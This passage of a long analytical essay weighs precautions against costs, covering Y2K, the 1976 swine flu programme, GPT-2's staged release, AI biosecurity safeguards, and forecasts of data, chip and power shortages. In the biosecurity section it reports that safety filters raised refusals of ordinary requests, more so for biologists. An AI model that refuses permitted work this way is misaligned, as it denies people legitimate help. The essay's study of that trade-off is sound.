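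Defenders of the spending reply that one country's preparations also helped others. The Senate committee thought that late starters had learned from early ones and that multinational companies had fixed systems in the countries where they operated. Some organisations had simply turned their computers' clocks back or switched to manual operation.

The Center's figures support part of this reply. In 1996, estimates put repairs at $1 to $2 per line of code, and people expected the price to rise, but automated tools cut it to a few cents. Repairing a 300,000-line program would have cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the 1996 estimates, but about $9,000 at three cents a line. Quiggin asks why Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, did not wait and copy others as Italy did. Many organisations probably could have waited, but somebody had to pay for the early work that made later repairs cheap.

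Unreported failures also complicate the comparison. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, said that embarrassment kept some overseas failures out of the press. The committee found 32 countries that had reported no incidents to the Center's website even though reliable news services had reported some. The missing reports probably don't change the main result, because a government would struggle to hide a national blackout, even if a company can hide a faulty invoice.

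Surveys before the date change showed that many American small businesses were not ready, yet few reported failures afterwards. Quiggin concludes that they had successfully followed a "fix on failure" strategy, repairing faults as they appeared, and that most large organisations could have done the same outside their most critical systems.

Events in 1999 also gave useful evidence before the deadline. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, partly because many organisations began their 2000 financial year then. That implied roughly twice as many failures in 2000. When 1999 passed without any reported failure of a critical system, Quiggin argues, the best forecast for 2000 was that there would be none.

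The greatest fear had been that chips built into lifts, power stations and other equipment would fail. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3% of them to fail, but by the end of 1999 tests suggested that only 0.001% would. A plant with 10,000 chips would have 200 to 300 failures at the forecast rate and probably none at the rate the tests suggested.

All three explanations apply to some part of Y2K. Mass failure of chips was never likely. Many small businesses could have had faults, but most escaped trouble or dealt with it cheaply. In large financial systems, the repairs probably averted serious harm. The International Y2K Cooperation Center thought many of these systems would otherwise have stopped working entirely. A software engineer who commented on Quiggin's *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years later, recalled finding faults in laboratory systems that served millions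 of patients. Quiggin, who had predicted in 1999 that Y2K would be a non-event, agreed that the repairs had mattered and succeeded where critical systems relied on correct dates.

The $100 billion also overstates the waste, because some organisations replaced old equipment a few years early and others made their first full inventory of their computers. But it leaves out the harm the warnings caused. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* quotes a view that the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, some people stockpiled goods, and at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day.

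Few people had a reason to find out whether the Y2K preparations were worth the money. Quiggin explains that a manager who proposed fixing faults as they appeared risked blame and lawsuits if something broke, while one who repaired everything was safe because a quiet new year would look like success. Australia's 17-page official report did not compare costs with benefits. *Y2K Aftermath* defended the spending, but the committee that wrote it had spent two years urging people to prepare. *A precautionary tale* (2002) notes that people asked about the cost most often said it had been worth it to be on the safe side.

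Quiggin recommends appointing official sceptics and evaluating precautionary programmes afterwards, though he doubts that these measures would have prevented the overspending on Y2K. The people running an AI testing programme could make it easier to evaluate by recording in advance which models its precautions do not cover and what harm they expect from those models.

### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Blood tests suggested that more than 200 had caught it. Scientists thought it was related to the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. Most people under 50 had no immunity to the new strain.

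| 1976 | Decision | What officials knew |
|---|---|---|
| March | President Ford asks Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population | The virus has spread between people on one base; manufacturers must start now to have vaccine by autumn |
| August | Congress makes the government liable for claims over vaccine injuries | Nobody has found another outbreak, even during the southern winter; insurers will not cover the manufacturers |
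| October | Vaccination begins | There is still no outbreak; trials on a few thousand volunteers have found no serious problem |
| December | Officials suspend the programme | Some vaccinated people have developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis |

The pandemic never came, but more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time the programme stopped. Later research put the added risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies some 400 extra cases. Trials on a few thousand people could not have detected a risk that small.

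Vaccination cannot explain why no pandemic came, because the virus had already gone months without spreading beyond Fort Dix when the first people received the vaccine. The danger was real in that the strain had passed from person to person, but one year without a pandemic is weak evidence of whether the chance had been 10% or far lower. The government's expert advisers had called a pandemic possible without giving a probability.

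Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the episode for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They criticised the experts for overconfidence in theories based on little evidence, and officials for deciding more than they had to and failing to plan how they would reconsider. The government had to decide in March whether to order vaccine, because production took months, but it could have stockpiled the vaccine, set conditions for using it, and decided later whether to inject people in October. One adviser raised the possibility of stockpiling that month, but the plan that reached Ford combined production and vaccination.

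Suppose, with invented numbers, that vaccinating everyone in October costs 50, including side effects, and that waiting for an outbreak first would cost 2,000 in extra illness and death if a pandemic came. If p is the chance of a pandemic, vaccinating in October is worthwhile when

2,000p > 50 × (1 − p)

The threshold is about 2.4%, so if the chance was 5% in March but had fallen to 1% by October, the government would have been right to order the vaccine and then leave it in storage.

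David Sencer made the asymmetry argument in 1976, when he ran the Centers for Disease Control (CDC). He wrote that the administration could tolerate unnecessary health spending better than unnecessary death and illness. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), he and Donald Millar, who directed the vaccination effort, still held that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

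The officials who argued against stockpiling the vaccine were defending their own decisions, but their case is stronger than it may seem. The flu vaccination programme reached about a fifth of the population in 11 weeks. At that pace, vaccinating everyone would have taken about a year, and flu can cross a country in weeks. A stockpile therefore helps only if the government can distribute it quickly, much as an emergency payments law helps only if an office can send out the money.

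### Precautions on AI models

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published only a small version at first because it worried people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI probably prevented little harm by withholding the model. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. For the next ten weeks, anyone could use a comparable model that OpenAI did not control, and no serious misuse came to light. This is similar to the comparison with Italy, but ten weeks is short and some misuse of text is hard to detect.

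Delaying the release of the full GPT-2 model also did fairly little harm. Outside researchers waited nine months for it but could study the smaller models in the meantime, and OpenAI could still change its plans, which it could not have done after publication. The delay may have done more harm to OpenAI's credibility. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and sceptics still cite GPT-2 when AI companies warn about newer models.

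Biological safeguards are a harder case because the possible harm is much greater. Bommasani and colleagues report that in May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

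Safeguards such as filters on dangerous requests slow down some legitimate work and use extra computing. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic found that an early version of the company's filters raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by about 24%. The increase in refusals may be larger for biologists, whose questions are more likely to resemble dangerous ones.

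In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published better evidence about the danger in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their trial, which ran from June to August 2025, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material.

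The main measure was how many participants completed the core sequence of tasks. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A trial of this size would detect even a doubling of the completion rate less than a third of the time.

Other results suggested a small benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the comparison group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three independent steps, the chance of completing all three would be 2.7 times as high.

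The trial therefore makes it less likely that the 2025 safeguards prevented a novice from making a weapon that year. It does not show that switching them on was a mistake, because Anthropic made that decision before the trial began, with only inconclusive tests to go on.

The trial also cannot show how much later models would help novices. More capable models might correct more of a novice's mistakes, and people may get better at using them. The trial did not measure how much AI helps trained biologists either. A company that removed safeguards from a 2026 model because of this result would be relying on a test of different models. Repeating the trial as models improve would make more sense, starting early enough to have results before the next release.

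### False alarms and later warnings

Even a good test produces some false alarms, and if these make people ignore later warnings, the harm can be much greater than the wasted money. The best evidence on whether false alarms have this effect comes from weather warnings.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas where different shares of warnings had been false. They used a statistical model to allow for other influences on casualties. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more. This suggests that people who had experienced more false alarms were slower to take shelter, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to warnings.

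Studies that ask people about their behaviour have found less of an effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they said they would take protective action, and people overestimated the warnings' accuracy. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter similarly found in *Crying Wolf* (1998) that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether coastal residents in the Carolinas evacuated before a hurricane.

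People's behavior in a storm may differ from their survey answers, so the casualty figures deserve more weight. But areas with many false alarms may differ from other areas in ways the model did not include, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

None of these numbers apply directly to AI. A household may hear several tornado warnings in a year and can see on the news that a storm passed close by. Warnings about transformative AI are rarer, more political and harder to check. After just one disappointing model, GPT-5, some American officials declared that the pessimists had been wrong.

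In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns that the same could happen whenever a named year passes without incident. Forecasters may mean the year as a median, but he thinks most people treat it as the date after which they can complain that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets presented the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. If transformative AI then arrived in 2035, the people who had worked longest on its risks might have lost much of their influence when governments most needed their advice.

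Ord therefore wants them to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI arrives late. They can do this without playing down the chance of an early arrival. Kokotajlo, for example, gives a 27% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, and a forecaster can report that figure while adding that, on the same forecast, AI will probably not have arrived by then.

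## Forecast shortages of data, chips and power

Planners also plan around shortages that may not come. A bottleneck is an input, such as data, chips or electricity, whose shortage would slow AI progress. A government that expects a lack of electricity to hold AI back until 2040 may postpone its unemployment scheme, then discover that developers have found a way around the shortage. If a utility builds power lines for data centres that never open, somebody still has to pay for them.

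To forecast a bottleneck, an analyst projects how much of the input developers will want and how much will be available, then finds the date when demand catches up with supply. If supply is S today and is multiplied by h each year, while demand is D and is multiplied by g, the number of years until they meet is

T = ln(S ÷ D) ÷ ln(g ÷ h)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that supply is 40 times today's demand and stays fixed while demand doubles every year. Demand catches up after 5.3 years. Doubling the supply delays this by only one year. If demand grows by 50% a year instead, it takes 9.1 years to reach the original supply.

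A forecast shortage of data, chips or power gives the date by which developers have to change what they do. Scarcity usually raises the price of an input, which encourages people to look for more of it or replace it. Progress slows only if the alternatives are much worse or arrive too late. How people will react is the hardest part to forecast, because the best substitute may not exist yet.

### Human-written text

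Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that language model developers would probably use up high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they expected the largest training datasets to match the whole usable stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

The largest datasets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens (a token is about 0.8 of an English word) and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web held 510 trillion tokens of text, though it could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that 10 to 40% of it was good enough to use, and that developers could train on the same text several times. These assumptions gave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens, 40 times the largest datasets. The formula gives 4.2 years until datasets reach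 that size, close to the result of their fuller model.

The forecast of a shortage in 2026 assumed that good text came mainly from sources such as books and Wikipedia. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than these curated collections, so developers had far more usable text than first forecast.

Villalobos and colleagues also considered what could replace public text once developers had used it all. Ten million people typing full-time could write 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and social media posts would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and using them would violate people's privacy. They considered AI-generated text more promising. OpenAI's models were reportedly already producing 100 billion words a day, though models trained repeatedly on their own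 output can start to produce repetitive, unrealistic text. Training on AI-generated text works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

Developers have since used several of these substitutes. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, including text that other AI models had written or extracted from documents. Many companies also train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, which requires problems with checkable answers more than new text. But generating the attempts takes a lot of computing, and people have to design many of the problems.

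Human text has become more expensive too. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. AI companies have paid nothing to most of the people whose web pages they used to train models.

The 2028 forecast could still be right about the supply of text. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that natural text will run out around 2029, and that training on problems may mostly bring out abilities a model already learned from text. If so, training on problems still depends on the text it is supposed to replace. Reports in late 2024 of smaller gains from training on more text are consistent with this, but they have other possible explanations. Success in mathematics also may not extend to fields such as law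 and management, where most advice and decisions can't be checked automatically.

The Villalobos forecast concluded that developers would probably overcome a shortage of data, though a planner who read only its title might have expected AI to stall. It cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who in 2023 put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at 10%. That chance is high enough to include in a timeline but far too low to justify delaying preparations.

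### Power, chips and memory

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, examined whether the computing used to train the largest models could keep growing fourfold each year. It calculated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by 2030. The table gives the results as multiples of the computing used for GPT-4.

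| Limit | Largest training run in 2030, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Data, including images and video | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delays as signals pass through the system | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would likely be possible, and that power would probably become the limit first, followed by chips.

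Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model in 2024, took about 27 megawatts (MW) of power. The projected 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to halve the power needed, and training to last three times as long. Power demand would therefore rise by a factor of 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3), or about 200, to roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

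Epoch AI expected American data centres to have about 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, and the best-supplied company might use about a quarter of that, or 8 GW, for one training run. The margin is small, because if total capacity reached only 80 GW and other uses still took 60 GW, the largest run would get about 5 GW, which is too little.

Later estimates also suggested that power could run short. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 9 GW and cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute then estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. When they made this estimate, Epoch AI put the total capacity of American AI data centres at about 5 GW.

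So far, developers have found enough power to keep building larger sites. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By September 2026, Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings at its campus in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI estimates their capacity at 618 MW, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). That is about 23 times the power Llama 3.1 needed.

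The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. The leading developers can increase their computing faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. If they used 25%, and their use quadrupled each year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it after about three years.

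In 2024, Epoch AI identified high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, as one of the constraints on chip production. In October 2025, the memory manufacturer SK Hynix said it had already sold its output for 2026. Two months later, its competitor Micron announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, to concentrate on larger customers such as data centres. The shortage also made ordinary memory much more expensive, which raised prices for people buying laptops and phones.

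### The internet's electricity in 1999

Alarm about computing's electricity use dates back to at least May 1999, when Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in *Forbes* that the internet used 8% of American electricity and all computing used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's power within a decade.

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the assumptions behind an estimate of the internet's electricity use, including how many machines there were and how much power each kind used. They found that the estimate was about eight times too high. Researchers at the laboratory later estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment, plus the manufacture of electronics, used around 3% of American electricity in 2000.

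The forecast therefore failed at its starting figure, before any judgment about growth. An eightfold error in today's figure moves the crossing date by three years if demand doubles every year, and by 22 years if demand grows by 10% a year. Analysts should therefore measure current use carefully before debating the trend, particularly when growth is slow.

The digital economy did not come close to using half of the grid's electricity. Total American electricity use hardly grew between 2007 and the early 2020s, partly because equipment became more efficient. But the rebuttal of that forecast would have been a poor reason to dismiss later ones, since the Berkeley laboratory estimates that data centres' electricity use tripled between 2014 and 2023, when it reached 4.4% of the national total.

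American power companies built too many gas-fired plants around 2000, and two large ones, Mirant and NRG Energy, filed for bankruptcy in 2003. Deregulation probably had much more to do with this than forecasts about the internet. Investors took many of the losses because they had financed the plants at their own risk. A regulated utility, by contrast, usually recovers the cost of power lines from all its customers, so households may pay for lines built for a data centre that never uses them.

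### The queue in Texas

By summer 2026, developers had asked to connect 474 GW of new demand to the main Texas grid, about 90% of it for data centres. POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) compares this with the grid's record peak of 91 GW, set in July.

The queue probably overstates future demand, because a developer can ask for power in several places and build in only one, and some applicants have neither finance nor a customer. Kern reports that Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". But even if most of it never comes, planners face a wide range. Texas would need to serve another 24 GW if 5% of the requested load arrives, and another 95 GW, more than its current peak, if 20% does.

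A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, is meant to identify serious projects. Applicants for 75 MW or more must show that they control a site, make financial commitments and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most large projects also had to post $50,000 per MW by 24 July to enter the grid operator's first joint study of their needs.

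That deposit is small for a serious developer. A 1 GW project would post $50 million, about 0.3% of what its chips might cost. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,700 watts per chip, the project could run about 590,000 chips, which would cost almost $18 billion at an illustrative price of $30,000 each.

On 3 August, before the study could begin, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue and stopped new approvals until it was complete. The research company BNEF estimates that the delay could cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Officials warned that the pause could also affect the grid operator's next long-term forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

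The audit had a stated end date, but its more than 250 questions cover topics like water use and tax breaks as well as electricity. The answers help with other decisions, but a signed customer or a large payment is better evidence of whether a project will be built.

KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of data center projects had responded to the grid operator's audit by 3 December, but only six of more than 400 were willing to publish their individual answers. ERCOT planned to finish the audit on 10 December and present it a week later. State environmental regulators resumed normal permit reviews in November, before anyone outside had seen the findings. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised another moratorium when she takes office in January, so developers can't be sure that passing the audit will let them build.

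The rules for leaving the queue also affect which projects stay in it. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes a draft rule under which a project that withdraws pays the utility's costs and gets back only 20% of what remains of its deposit. If $20 million remains, a developer that has almost given up would recover only $4 million by leaving, so it may stay in case its prospects improve. A full refund would make it easier to leave, but also cheaper to enter without a serious plan. The state could partly avoid this tradeoff by offering a large refund early and a smaller one after engineers have begun work.

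### Paying for reserved power in Ohio

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped accepting new data centres in 2023, citing the limits of its grid and rapidly rising projections of demand. In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved a data-centre tariff, which sets prices and contract terms for these customers, and told the utility to lift its moratorium. PUCO (2025) said the terms would protect other customers from the cost of underused investments.

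New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* describes AEP Ohio's terms for new data centres larger than 25 MW. Each data centre must sign a 12-year contract, with minimum charges that rise over the first four years. Leaving early costs three years of payments. Developers without strong enough credit must also provide collateral equal to half of their minimum charges.

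Suppose a data centre reserves 500 MW, and the utility needs $40 million a year to pay for the lines that serve it. If the data centre uses only 200 MW and pays for what it uses, it contributes $16 million and other customers cover $24 million. If it must pay for at least 85% of what it reserved, as in Ohio after the early years, it contributes $34 million and other customers cover $6 million.

The exit fee also discourages developers from reserving power they don't expect to need. The fee is three years of minimum payments, or $102 million. A developer that is 90% sure of building has an expected exit cost of about $10 million. One that signs contracts in five places and builds in one would owe $408 million for the other four. Developers know their plans better than the utility does, and the contract gives them a reason to reveal those plans.

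The Ohio queue shrank at each step.

| Stage | Requests remaining |
|---|---|
| Initial interest | More than 30,000 MW |
| Developer requests and pays for an engineering study | 13,023 MW |
| Developer signs a contract | 5,642 MW |

More of the queue dropped out when developers had to request a study than when they had to sign the contract. According to the law firm Vorys, the study was expected to cost only $10,000 to $100,000. A project that drops out at that price was probably never close to construction, although some developers may have gone elsewhere or needed more than the 45 days they had to apply. AEP Ohio had also signed contracts for 12,219 MW before the new rules, and it currently exempts those customers from the rules.

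The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in court, says the utility never used the 30,000 MW as a planning forecast. *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (Evans) quotes the association's president, who complains that the utility has not changed what it tells PJM, the regional grid operator, about future demand. The utility's parent company told PJM in September 2025 that its projections included projects whose developers had requested and paid for a study (AEP, 2025). In February, the utility said it would use the smaller signed total for transmission planning. If so, it is fairer to compare 13,023 MW with 5,642 MW, a fall of 57% instead of more than 80%.

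The building programme has not shrunk with the queue. AEP's contracted new demand across all its states reached 56 GW in February 2026, according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast*. AEP's chief executive said the demand was "not speculative" because customers had signed agreements. By October, contracted demand was 84 GW, after a 22% jump that Howland (2026), in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*, attributes mainly to one 10.4 GW data centre in Ohio.

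That project is almost twice as large as everything developers had signed under the Ohio tariff by February. Its developer, SB Energy, has committed to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission, according to AEP Ohio (2026). This protects other customers as long as SB Energy can pay. A signed contract shows that a customer is willing to take a risk, but if demand for AI falls sharply, many customers could fail together. Power lines also last for decades, so a data centre that closes after its 12-year contract may leave other customers with part of the cost.

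### Which shortages arrived, and who paid

| Forecast shortage | Outcome by late 2026 | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text before 2026 | Did not stop progress, because developers found substitutes | AI developers, through computing, licences and settlements |
| Chips and memory | Arrived in part: supply grew fast, but demand grew faster | AI companies and buyers of ordinary electronics |
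| Power for AI | Arrived in part, as delays in particular places | Developers, and electricity customers in some regions |
| Power for the internet, forecast in 1999 | Did not appear on anything like the forecast scale | Mainly investors in surplus power plants, though the internet forecast was not the main cause |

Electricity customers can pay for a shortage before anyone knows how large it will be. The US grid operator PJM holds auctions to secure generating capacity in advance, and higher demand forecasts raise the price even if some of that demand never appears. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that existing and forecast data centres added about $9.3 billion to the cost of capacity for the year beginning in June 2025.

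Ohio's tariff does little about this because it mainly covers the cost of power lines. In August 2026, PUCO ordered AEP Ohio to also protect other customers from data centres' effect on energy prices. The manufacturers want independent experts to verify demand forecasts before customers pay costs based on them. That would be useful even if the tariff works as intended, because a state can protect its customers from the cost of unused power lines while they still pay for speculative requests in other states.

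## Finding out why earlier progress stalled

AI progress might slow for reasons other than a shortage of text, chips or power, and planners will need to know the cause because it affects how long the slowdown is likely to last. If a funder has withdrawn its money, progress can resume when another one steps in. If a method has reached its limits, the field may wait decades for a new idea. If the tests have become too easy to register improvement, progress hasn't slowed, and a government would be mistaken to postpone its unemployment scheme.

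A stall is a period in which progress falls well below what people expected from their effort. An investigator therefore needs an expectation that someone stated before the results came in, preferably with a date and a measure. Otherwise it is easy to exaggerate the earlier hopes.

The next step is to separate results from inputs. Suppose a research programme expects to halve a translation system's errors with €40 million, but errors fall by only 29%. If the programme received the full €40 million, it fell short of its forecast. If it received only €20 million, it matched the forecast, because a second 29% fall with the remaining €20 million would cut the original errors by about half.

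If there is still a shortfall, the investigator can list the possible causes and look for evidence that would tell them apart.

| Possible cause | What investigators would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Technical limit | Well-funded groups in different places get stuck at the same point |
| Missing complement, such as fast computers | The same method starts to work once the complement arrives |
| Funding withdrawn | Results were still improving when the money stopped, and groups that kept their money continued to improve |
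| Poor measurement | A better test, or a different baseline, shows progress |
| Attention moved elsewhere | Researchers left for another field while the method was still improving |

Several of these can be true at once, and the cause that starts a stall may not be the one that prolongs it.

### Splitting progress into its parts

Progress accounting estimates how much of an improvement came from each input. For language models, analysts usually treat better software as a saving in training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. If a new method reaches the same level of ability with a third of the compute, its efficiency gain is three, and

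effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If training compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. That growth could later drop to fourfold because efficiency stopped improving, or because training compute grew by only a third. The two explanations call for different responses, which is a reason to measure both factors.

Measurements of AI software progress are still very rough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from a factor of about 1.1 to 300. It gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% interval from two to 50. With this much uncertainty, software progress could slow by half without anyone outside the AI companies being able to tell.

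In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one innovation from a system, retrain it, and measure how much more compute it needs to perform as well as before. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used ablation to investigate an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of the innovations tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, but the innovations together saved only a factor of 7.9, so their benefits overlap.

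They found much larger gains when they varied the amount of compute. They compared the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 2023 training budgets and could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better division of compute between model size and the amount of training text made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is uncertain, since an earlier version of the paper put it at 6,930-fold and, as Epoch AI points out, the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude.

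If the finding is right, a shortage of chips could be mistaken for a shortage of ideas. Suppose a new design's advantage over the old one grows with the square root of training compute. While compute grows fourfold a year, measured efficiency doubles every year, even if nobody invents anything new. If compute stops growing, measured efficiency stops improving too. An observer might conclude that researchers had run out of ideas, even though the earlier gains had come from growth in compute rather than new ideas.

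Whether progress appears to have stalled can also depend on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

These experiments did not compare different training texts. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026) combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same period, and tested the resulting small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. These gains overlap, since the reported combined yearly improvement compounds to a factor of about 15 over six years, less than the 44 obtained by multiplying the two factors.

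Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that data explained most of the gains. He contrasts Llama 2, which was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with Qwen3, which was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Since many benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, some of the improvement may come from better preparation for those benchmarks.

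Patel and Han also caution against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Much of it made larger training runs possible by preventing them from failing or running out of memory, and experiments on small models will miss that benefit. Careful filtering of text may help large models less than small ones.

### Machine translation after ALPAC

In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated a small set of Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown work, said that machine translation in important fields might be a reality within three to five years. American agencies that wanted to read Soviet science paid for about a decade of research. In November 1966, their advisory committee, ALPAC, reported that it saw no prospect of useful machine translation any time soon. ALPAC (1966) favoured improving human translation, with some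 help from machines.

The results had fallen short of Dostert's forecast. Hutchins (1996) reports in *ALPAC* that the Air Force's system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because of editing and production, while outside contractors took at least 65. ALPAC also calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers, because unedited machine output took them about twice as long to read.

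But some of its other evidence was weak. ALPAC put government spending at $20 million, while Hutchins thinks the true figure for American research was nearer $12 million to $13 million. The committee also compared the 1954 sentences with newer translations of general scientific text and found the old ones more readable. The 1954 program only translated sentences its designers had chosen, so this comparison could not show whether the technology had improved. When 22 translators tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six noticed little difference, but the main report emphasised the complaints.

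Early machine translation researchers also lacked adequate computers and linguistic theory. Hutchins (1995), in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*, describes computers with too little memory, slow storage and no high-level programming languages. Linguists could offer little help with syntax, and those in the United States had virtually ignored meaning.

Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Harvard's ended in 1964, and Georgetown had received no funding since 1963. The ALPAC report came later, so it cannot have caused this initial stall. It did help to end most American government funding for about two decades, though projects continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

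An investigator can study the effect of losing funding by comparing groups that lost it with groups that faced similar technical problems but kept their money. According to Hutchins, machine translation research continued to progress in Europe and Japan while American work suffered. In Canada, the METEO system began translating weather forecasts in the late 1970s. Forecasts have a small vocabulary and repetitive sentences, so METEO avoided much of the difficulty that general translation systems had failed to overcome.

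Nobody abroad worked out how to translate general text during that decade either. Most likely, technical limits and a lack of complementary inputs caused the first stall, and the loss of funding then prolonged it in the United States. The comparison between countries is imperfect because Canada and the European institutions needed far more translation between their own languages than the American government did.

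ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, recommended funding research on computers and language at a reasonably large scale because small experiments had "proved seriously deceptive". A small test in 1954 had made a method look better than it was. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small tests can also make a good method look ordinary, as they would have with the transformer. Testing at several scales guards against both mistakes.

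### British AI after the Lighthill report

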